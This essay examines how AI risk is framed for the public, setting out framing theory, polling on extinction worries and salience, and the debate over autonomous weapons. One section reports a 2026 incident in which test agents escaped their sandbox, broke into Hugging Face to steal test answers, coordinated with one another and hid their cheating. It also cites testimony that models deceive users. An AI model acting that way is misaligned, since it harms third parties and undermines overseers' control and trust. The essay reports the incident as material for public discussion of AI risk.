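# Framing AI Risk for the Public: Military Robots, Extinction and Everyday Harms

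## What a framing is and how the three framings differ

Public communication about AI risk means explaining to people outside the field how artificial intelligence could do harm and what anyone might do about it. Researchers, campaigners, officials, journalists and AI companies all do this. Such warnings began before the technology existed. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world, killer robots have appeared in science fiction since the 1920s, and the mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage.

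AI risk is too broad to explain all at once, so communicators often start with one of three framings. The military framing focuses on weapons and warfare, especially machines that select and attack people. The extinction framing focuses on the possible death or permanent disempowerment of humanity. The everyday-harms framing focuses on problems people encounter in ordinary life, such as lost jobs, scams, bias and harm to children.

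### Entman's four functions

Social scientists used the word "framing" loosely until the communication scholar Robert Entman tried to define it in *Framing* (1993). To frame, he wrote, is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a particular reading of the matter. That reading can define a problem (what somebody or something is doing, and what harm results), identify its cause, morally judge whoever is behind the cause, and propose a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the source, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the solution. One sentence can do several of these things, and a text need not do all four.

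(Entman's own word for prominence is "salience". Pollsters use the same word for how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, which is a different thing.)

What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. According to Entman, American news coverage before the 1991 war with Iraq offered two remedies: war now, or sanctions now and probably war later. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Because hardly anyone publicised that option, few people came to support it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

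The scheme fits writing about AI well enough. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) used Entman's functions to sort texts about generative AI, which produces text and images, and found five recurring remedies: expand access to the technology, resist it, regulate it, reform it, or devise ways to soften its harms. The first two are opposed even though the texts share a topic, so a communicator who has chosen a topic still has to choose a remedy.

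### Emphasis framing and equivalence framing

Researchers use "framing" for two different things. Equivalence framing puts the same facts in different words, such as saying that two-thirds of voters favour a policy or that one-third oppose it. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* calls these "different sides of the same coin". Emphasis framing selects different aspects of an issue, so the audience receives different facts.

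The classic demonstration of equivalence framing is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

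| Programme | Wording in lives saved | Wording in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain outcome (200 live, 400 die) | 72% chose it | 22% chose it |
| Gamble (one-third chance that all 600 live) | 28% chose it | 78% chose it |

The expected number of survivors is 200 in every cell, since one-third of 600 is 200. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Each further death also adds a little less to the sense of loss, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, and people prefer the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

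Equivalence framing is possible with AI risk, since a speaker can give the same forecast as a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone or a nine in ten chance that it does not. But the dispute over how to talk about AI is mostly about emphasis. Someone who opens with autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision) is talking about different machines, victims and laws from someone who opens with job losses.

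Entman reports a closer example from American opinion research. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

In the disease problem, switching preference is inconsistent because only the wording has changed. When an emphasis framing shifts opinion, the audience may be responding sensibly to something it had not thought about. The 50-point swing in the disease problem therefore doesn't show how far a change of topic would move opinion about AI, which only experiments with actual AI messages can measure.

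### One event under three framings

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks by itself. According to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The agent found a way out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the hidden answers to the test. It obtained several credentials and some internal datasets.

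Here is how a communicator might put that event under the military framing:

> An AI agent told to pass a test attacked a target that nobody had chosen for it. If software like that controlled a weapon, the next target could be a crowd of people. Governments should sign a treaty that requires a human to make every decision to kill.

Under the extinction framing:

> A leading AI company lost control of its own system. That company and its rivals are trying to build systems far more capable than any human, and nobody knows how to control those either. Governments should halt the work until scientists can show that it is safe, because losing control of one of those systems could kill everyone.

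And under the everyday-harms framing:

> A company loosened the safety limits on its product, and the product broke into another firm's computers. Next time it could be your hospital or your bank. The company should pay for the damage, and the law should make it test its products behind locked doors.

The opening sentence of each version is a fair account of what happened. Most of the framing happens in the second sentence, where the writer decides what the event is an example of: a machine that picks its own targets, a technology beyond its makers' control, or a careless firm. That choice largely determines the remedy. The military version omits that no weapon was involved, and the extinction version omits that the disclosed damage was limited. The everyday version leaves out the strangest part, which came to light in September. About 10,000 agents had taken part in the tests, some 1,200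 of them had joined a shared message board, and around 700 had helped with the break-in. They also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating.

Those figures come from testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, at a hearing that included something close to all three framings. Its official title, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, included the phrase "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", which is the language of national defence, though not of weapons. The chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, treated the matter as ordinary liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said that next time "we may not be so lucky". One speaker can also mix framings. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face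 breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that three weeks before the hearing, Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited warnings of existential risk in support of the inquiry.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Who is responsible | Remedy | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Machines choose whom to kill | Armed forces hand the decision to software | Governments, militaries, arms makers | Treaty or law requiring human decision | Now and the next few years |
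| Extinction | Humanity dies or loses power for good | Developers build AI they cannot control | Leading AI companies, governments that let them race | Halt or ban on superintelligence | Years to decades |
| Everyday harms | Lost jobs, scams, bias, harm to children | Firms release and use AI without safeguards | Companies that make or use it, regulators | Liability, product rules, worker protection | Now |

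The rows describe typical cases, and actual messages stray from them. Some scholars also divide the subject differently, and neither of the two schemes described here has a separate category for weapons. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics and sorted the negative stories they described into the "existentially spectacular", in which AI surpasses humanity and takes over, and the "individually threatening", in which it endangers people's livelihoods and safety. A study cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) found four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balanced view, and effective accelerationism, which favours faster development.

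### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, including science, strategy and social skill. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that does most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The term refers to ability alone, so a superintelligence need not be conscious, have a body or wish anyone harm. The main argument that it could arrive quickly goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that did this work better than people could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. At the Senate hearing, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", and Hobbhahn said the leading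 laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. People disagree about how fast this cycle of improvement would run and whether it would stall.

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct it, restrain it or switch it off. It comes in degrees. OpenAI lost control of its agents temporarily and in one place, while the extinction framing concerns a loss that nobody can reverse. The usual argument for that danger is that a system pursuing any goal has a reason to stop people from shutting it down or changing the goal, since either would make it worse at achieving the original goal, and that a more capable system will be better at stopping them. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun answer that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless somebody programs it in. A more immediate worry is whether people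 would notice a loss of control in time. Hobbhahn testified that models already knowingly deceive their users while pursuing other goals, and that one OpenAI model's reasoning was partly in a form that humans could not fully understand.

An army that fields an autonomous weapon hands over a decision on purpose rather than losing control in this sense, and a rule can forbid the handover. No developer intends to lose control of a superintelligence, so people who fear that outcome tend to ask for limits on building the system as well as on using it.

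### Why public opinion matters for AI policy

Communicators care about framing because they expect public opinion to affect what governments do. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) give the standard reasons in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. People have more trust in rules that match their preferences and comply with them more readily. Public opinion also affects which policies elected officials can credibly pursue, and it contributes to movements for or against regulation.

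In their own survey experiment in December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, after a balanced introduction to AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. Across all three topics, people preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation, by 12 percentage points. The topic made more difference to who they thought should regulate AI. Respondents leaned more clearly towards international rules for warfare, but had no clear preference between governments and companies for the workplace. Because the introductions were balanced, the experiment did not test the effect of a one-sided message, but the results suggest that people favour different remedies for different AI problems even before they hear from campaigners.

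However, public opinion does not automatically become policy. Lundgren and Tallberg find that the American approach, which stresses innovation and the market, is the furthest from what the public, including Americans, wants. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three governments' calls for public comment on AI. Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, and officials gave little sign of having acted on them. The few people who answer such calls are a poor sample of any public, so these cases are weak evidence of what large, organised public opinion could achieve.

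Entman raises a deeper problem. If support for a policy is 40 percent under one frame, 50 percent under a second and 60 percent under a third, it is unclear which figure is the public's real opinion. An official who wants to follow public opinion has no neutral frame to consult, and a campaigner who cites the 60 percent has partly produced that figure.

### Effective is not the same as accurate

A framing is effective if it changes what an audience believes, wants or does. It is accurate if the problem is real, the causal story is right and the omissions do not mislead. Experiments with audiences can measure effectiveness but not accuracy. Judging accuracy requires evidence about AI and, for the extinction framing, depends on forecasts that nobody can yet check. A communicator therefore has to judge the two separately, since an audience may be persuaded by a false account of the danger or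 unmoved by a true one.

Complaints about inaccuracy are common. Chubb and colleagues interviewed academics who all agreed that stories about AI swing unhelpfully between threat and miracle cure, and they conclude that the dominant stories mislead the public. But the interviews date from the summer of 2020, and they record what experts thought of the stories rather than what audiences took from them.

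The dispute over the word "rogue" illustrates how the framings differ. Like many reporters, Fatimah (2026) used it in a headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in an interview with Stokel-Walker, saying that the agent had a task and cheated to complete it. Hobbhahn accepted it if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, not a machine with malicious goals of its own. Stephen Casper of Harvard focused on the company instead, saying that the test seemed neither well contained nor well monitored.

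These accounts are compatible, but each identifies a different cause. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that human-like descriptions can exaggerate how independent AI systems are and hide the decisions of the people who build and run them. For example, "The agent escaped" and "OpenAI failed to contain the agent" are both true of what happened in July 2026, but only the second mentions the company.

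## Deciding what the message should change, and finding out what people already believe

A communicator has to decide which effect on the audience to aim for. There are at least five possibilities.

| Aim | What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People know what the danger is and how it could come about | Quiz them |
| Concern | People say they are worried when someone asks | Offer a scale from "not at all" to "very" |
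| Salience | People rank AI higher among the country's problems | Ask for the most important problem without offering a list |
| Support for a policy | People favour a particular law or treaty | Describe the policy and its costs, and ask whether they are for it |
| Action | People write to a politician, give money, join a group or switch their vote | Count how many do it |

Survey data don't fit very well with the idea that people first learn about a danger, then start to worry, rank it above other problems, back a policy and finally do something.

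Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average, about what they would get by guessing on a true-or-false quiz. Daily users of AI were much more confident (82% said they understood the basics) but hardly better informed (49% right). Most respondents still had a view on regulation, with 59% wanting it to be strict and 25% preferring it to be minimal.

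Learning more about AI does not reliably make people more worried about it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and another in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more.

Support for a policy can change even when concern about AI doesn't. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers interviewed about 1,300 American adults in February and March and again in June and July, nearly all of them the same people. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The local effects of data centres may be one reason opposition rose without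 an increase in pessimism about AI. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in a March Quinnipiac University poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

Getting people to act is harder still. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Yet hardly anyone answered the US call for public comment that Aaronson and Moreno studied. Few people ever hear of such calls, so the comparison is crude, but people also need to believe that acting would make a difference. In Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver feared that self-driving trucks would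 take his job, and brought up the killer robots of the film *Terminator*. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

One video might teach viewers how an AI system could come to resist being switched off, another might frighten them, and a third might get a thousand of them to phone their senator. Which is best depends on the aim. How much a message can still change also matters. A campaign for compulsory safety standards gains little by persuading more people when 86% of the public already agree. It would gain more by making some of that 86% care enough to vote on the issue.

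### American opinion in autumn 2026

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, and 34% expected the reverse.

The pollsters also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse by people. The question can't support that conclusion, because someone who fears both dangers, but misuse slightly more, gives the same answer as someone who has never thought about autonomous agents.

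When they don't have to choose between dangers, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026). So the forced choice doesn't show that two-thirds of the audience would dismiss a warning about loss of control. It is better evidence about where to begin, since a story with a human culprit starts from the danger that more people put first.

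The fullest account of views on the pace of AI comes from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of respondents held that view, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. About a quarter thought the pace was about right, and only 8% thought it was too slow.

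AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be for the US government. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave those answers for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. So the extinction framing and the everyday-harms framing can each appeal to a goal that most adults already consider important. But respondents rated each goal separately, so we can't tell whether they would put human control or worker protection first if the two conflicted.

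People want restraint, but they seem to prefer a slowdown to a halt. That was CBS News's headline finding, and the Quinnipiac University Poll found something similar when it offered four options for what American AI companies should do. 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The combined 77% is well above the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, but the two questions differ. AP-NORC asked people to judge the speed of development, while Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and mentioned safety in at least one of the answers. Support may also look different when pollsters add that China could pull ahead.

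### The gap between concern and salience

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The interviewer offers no list, and people may name more than one problem. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone in July, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports that 1% of adults, answering without prompting, named technology among the country's main problems in both August and September. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Yet in the same month, 73% of adults told another pollster that they were concerned about a threat to human survival.

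Part of that gap could come from how Gallup sorts answers, since it might count a complaint that AI is taking people's jobs as unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, so that category can't include many AI answers.

A better test asks the same people both questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

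That leaves about 2% who did both. So around 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) made AI a top issue, compared with around 5% of the others (4 out of 73). The figures are rounded and the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who think AI will probably end humanity are barely more likely to treat it as a political priority.

The midterm elections of November 2026 fit the same pattern. The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). Shortly before the election, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters'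 leading priorities. AI played a part in some major races, though largely through arguments over data centres.

One reason for the gap is that people can be very concerned about twenty things but keep only a few at the top of their minds. Gallup's respondents gave about 1.3 answers each in September, so AI could only enter the list by replacing something like the price of food.

Distance is probably another reason. Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. The figures on jobs partly support this. In the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 58% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on employment, but in the earlier wave only 29% worried about losing their own job or hours to it. Another 30% of that earlier sample was not working, so the share among people with work was about 41%. Saad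 (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a lower figure for a different question. There, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. If that rise continues, job loss will seem less distant.

Events can raise salience much faster. Fewer than 0.5% of Gallup's respondents named war in the Middle East in February 2026, but after the United States went to war with Iran, 5% did in March and 8% in April. After news of the Hugging Face break-in in July, the technology category rose only from under 0.5% to 1%, which is too small a change to be meaningful in a sample of this size.

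Jain compares AI to abortion as a political issue. Polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If AI follows the same course, a message sent before a crisis may have more effect on how people explain the crisis when it comes than on how highly they rank AI today. Nobody has shown this yet, and a campaign that needs votes next year can't wait for the evidence.

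### How the wording of a question changes the answer

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. The pollster YouGov had recently found that 18% of respondents were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" is ambiguous. A respondent might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious.

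So they asked about worry and probability separately. When asked how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% of people said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. That was in 2023, when AI was a much smaller part of people's lives. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI. The two questions differ too much to measure a trend, but it would be wrong to assume that people are still as calm as they were in 2023.

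The questions about extinction produced an even wider range of answers.

| What people said | Year | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 2023 | 46% | YouGov, cited by Rethink Priorities |
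| Very or somewhat likely that AI will cause extinction, no time limit | 2023 | 44% | YouGov, cited by Rethink Priorities |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | 2023 | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | 2023 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 2023 | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

The last three rows come from the same people, so neither the passage of time nor a different sample can explain the drop from 22% to 4%. Adding a deadline to the question more than halved the number, and making people pick a single cause cut it further. Nuclear war was clearly the most common choice, at 42%. A person can think that AI might well wipe out humanity and still expect nuclear war to happen first and wipe us out.

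The difference between 73% and 27% probably has more to do with the phrase "could potentially threaten" than with the word "concerned", because YouGov got almost the same result in 2023 with "concerned" as with "likely". To be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, a person only has to accept that it is possible, while the 27% said that extinction was the likely outcome. The 27% figure also covers registered voters, not all adults. A campaigner who cites the 73% as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone is misreporting it.

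How a survey describes AI also matters. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, whereas Rethink Priorities found 48% three months later. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines. It also offered fewer answer options, and 46% of its respondents chose the middle one, equal good and harm.

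Softer wording doesn't always change the results much, though. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause in some AI research, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's polls. Rethink Priorities suggested that the difference might be due to its more neutral question, which mentioned people who opposed a pause. But one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view, and 60% still supported a pause.

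Some questions practically supply the answer. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", with biological and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Of the respondents, 63% said yes and 17% said no. The 17% is perhaps the more surprising result, since it is hard to see why anyone would say no.

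Still, people do have some real opinions about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared the same people's answers across its two survey waves. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres, on a scale where 0 means the first answer is no help in predicting the second and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. So people partly stick to their views, but there is a fair amount of room to persuade them.

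Many people have also not yet adopted a political party's position on AI policy. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party.

The safest way for a communicator to learn what an audience already believes is to start with open questions and mention danger only later. After an interviewer brings up human extinction, they can no longer find out whether people would have thought of it themselves.

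### How far American findings travel

Most of these surveys cover only the United States, and salience is the measure that depends most on the country. In 2025 Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), Americans most often named politics, which came first in only eight other countries. A message about AI and jobs may get attention more easily where the economy tops the list, but it will also compete there with more immediate worries about money.

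Levels of concern also differ between countries. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Respondents in richer countries mostly expressed worry and futuristic expectations, while those in developing countries were more enthusiastic about AI's potential. The survey predates ChatGPT, so these levels may have changed. They also cite a more recent study which found that individual differences shape views of AI more than national culture does. If so, an American result about young people or heavy users of AI, for example, might apply to similar people elsewhere even when the national average does not.

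Their own survey, run from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and how good or bad overall. The scenarios ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did. The experts also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when judging whether a scenario was good. The two groups' views were closer on AI making medical diagnoses and further apart on AI deciding legal cases.

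The experts in that study were academics in general, not AI risk campaigners, who may well be more worried than the public. But either group would go wrong by using their own reactions to guess what an audience already believes.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment found that a sample spanning seven countries preferred safety to innovation in policy, so Americans are probably not unusual in wanting restraint. The gap between concern and salience may also exist in other countries, because people everywhere can worry about many problems but put only a few first. The particular numbers may differ, though, so a campaign in Brazil or India would have to ask people there.

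## Opening with military robots

The military framing fits into one sentence: armed forces are letting machines decide whom to kill, and a treaty or law should keep that decision with a person. (Warnings that AI could help somebody make a biological weapon are a separate message, although both involve weapons.)

The audience can follow this opening without accepting any forecast. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radar signals and dives into the source. Once the Harpy finds a target that fits its program, the people who launched it can no longer stop it.

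People still decide when to launch the Harpy and what it should look for. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Council on Foreign Relations that a human is always involved at some level, and that the technology changes "where the human is involved". Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which requires more than having a person somewhere in the process. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) explains the term to mean that the person must be able to understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the result. An officer with ten seconds to approve each target on a screen is "in the loop" but probably can't do most of these things.

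### Slaughterbots

The best-known example of this framing is *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film from November 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. In the film, a technology executive on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. He boasts that nuclear weapons are obsolete, since $25 million buys enough of these drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then get hold of the drones and assassinate members of Congress and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the drones only combine and shrink technologies that already exist.

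The film got more than two million views on YouTube and was screened at the UN weapons talks in Geneva the same month. Russell wanted to show that autonomous weapons can become weapons of mass destruction, because one person can launch as many as they can afford. Killing 10,000 people with rifles takes a lot of soldiers, any of whom might refuse. Russell also hoped to replace the *Terminator* in people's minds with something more realistic.

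Scharre thought the film was unrealistic. In an op-ed that CNAS (2017) excerpts, he wrote that its slick production "helps to gloss over its leaps of logic" and called it "very much science fiction". Armies already work on jamming and shooting down small drones, and he pointed out that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also criticized the proposed ban, arguing that it would not prevent terrorists from building crude weapons and might not even cover the drones in the film, since they are good at hitting only their intended targets.

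Russell and three co-authors replied in January 2018. They still found it plausible that such weapons could kill on a mass scale, said the history of arms control contradicts Scharre's pessimism about bans, and called it wishful thinking to believe that an unregulated arms race would make people safer. Scharre's final response, in CNAS (2018), was that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because that depends on politics and institutions as well as engineering.

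A Swiss government laboratory later tested one of the film's premises by setting off a three-gram charge against a model of a head, and concluded that the victim would be very unlikely to survive. The test did not address the harder question of whether anyone could get thousands of such charges past defences. Scharre's point about countermeasures is convincing for an army base, but less so for students on a campus. Both sides could be right about the treaty, since a ban can't stop a terrorist from building drones by hand but might stop factories from making the millions that Russell was worried about.

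Nobody in this exchange measured how the film affected its viewers. Its two million views show only that it spread.

### How firm public opposition is

Polls about autonomous weapons usually find more opponents than supporters. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports the result campaigners like best. In December 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries about using such weapons, and 62% were against, 21% for and 17% unsure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, paid for the survey.

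Campaigners have a legal reason to care about such numbers. Under the Martens Clause in the law of war, people in cases no treaty covers are still protected by "the dictates of the public conscience". If the public finds killing by machine abhorrent, campaigners can argue that it already breaks the law.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the claim in 2013 and found about 55% of Americans opposed to autonomous weapons. Half of her respondents read about "lethal robots" and the campaign to stop "killer robots", and the other half read about "robotic weapons" and a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". Millar and Moon (2015) report in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that the wording made no difference to the results. So the lurid name probably neither gains nor loses a communicator support.

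Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, then asked how much arguments could reduce this opposition. Among American respondents who read only a plain description of autonomous weapons, 48% opposed developing them and 38% approved. Others read that the military would use the weapons either to protect American troops on ships and bases or to attack, and that they either were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons looked more useful or more necessary. Horowitz concludes in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that opposition depends on context and that it is too early to say that the public conscience forbids these weapons.

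In *How not to measure the public conscience*, Carpenter (2016) argues that Horowitz tested only arguments in the weapons' favour. None of his respondents read about robots going haywire or killing civilians, and she points out that some people will also support torture if the question assumes that it works. When she had asked people to explain their views in their own words, most supporters of the weapons wanted to protect their own side's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. Horowitz replied that he had chosen favourable conditions on purpose. Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed, he said, so the interesting test was whether favourable information about the weapons would shift their views.

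Both have a point. Carpenter's method is better for finding out what people think before they hear any arguments, but during a campaign they will also hear from the other side, which will certainly mention the troops. Millar and Moon add a warning about such questions. If a pollster asks whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism, people can answer based on their views about terrorism without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. A question about weapons that save soldiers' lives may similarly measure feelings about soldiers.

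Fear of machines from films might also explain some of the opposition to autonomous weapons. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter examined this in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment with Americans. People who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the link was stronger when the survey mentioned such films first. However, mentioning the films did not by itself raise or lower opposition. A *Terminator* reference seems able to trigger an existing fear, but unlikely to have much effect on someone who never had it. And since people choose what they watch, the films may not have caused the opposition.

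The most informative newer experiment is in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-backed force preparing to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, and chose between a drone with a human pilot and one that would pick its own target. When given no information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone.

Other groups learned how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone (the number who chose it divided by the number who did not) doubled, which would raise the share choosing it from 7% to roughly 13%. When the piloted drone was slightly riskier, the odds were another ten times higher, which would bring the share to roughly 60%. Making the piloted drone much riskier produced no clear further increase, so a sizeable minority still rejected the autonomous drone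 even when it was clearly safer for civilians.

The starting figure may have been so low because people expected the autonomous drone to make more mistakes. A separate sample of 300 people guessed that it would misidentify its target about 55% of the time, compared with about 37% for the piloted one. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues have since run a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* People in all four countries responded to the risk of error in much the same way, and it did not matter whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

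This is a problem for a message that relies on the claim that machines make mistakes. The claim may be true today, but support based on it could disappear as soon as a manufacturer produces figures showing fewer mistakes. The objection that no machine should decide who dies does not have that weakness. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) likewise argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results.

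It is less clear how many people hold the moral objection firmly. About 66% of the opponents in the 2020 Ipsos poll said that letting machines make lethal decisions would "cross a moral line". But in the drone experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* found only limited evidence that people who cared more about human dignity were more opposed. People may give the moral reason when a pollster asks, then set it aside when they think acting on it would lead to more civilian deaths.

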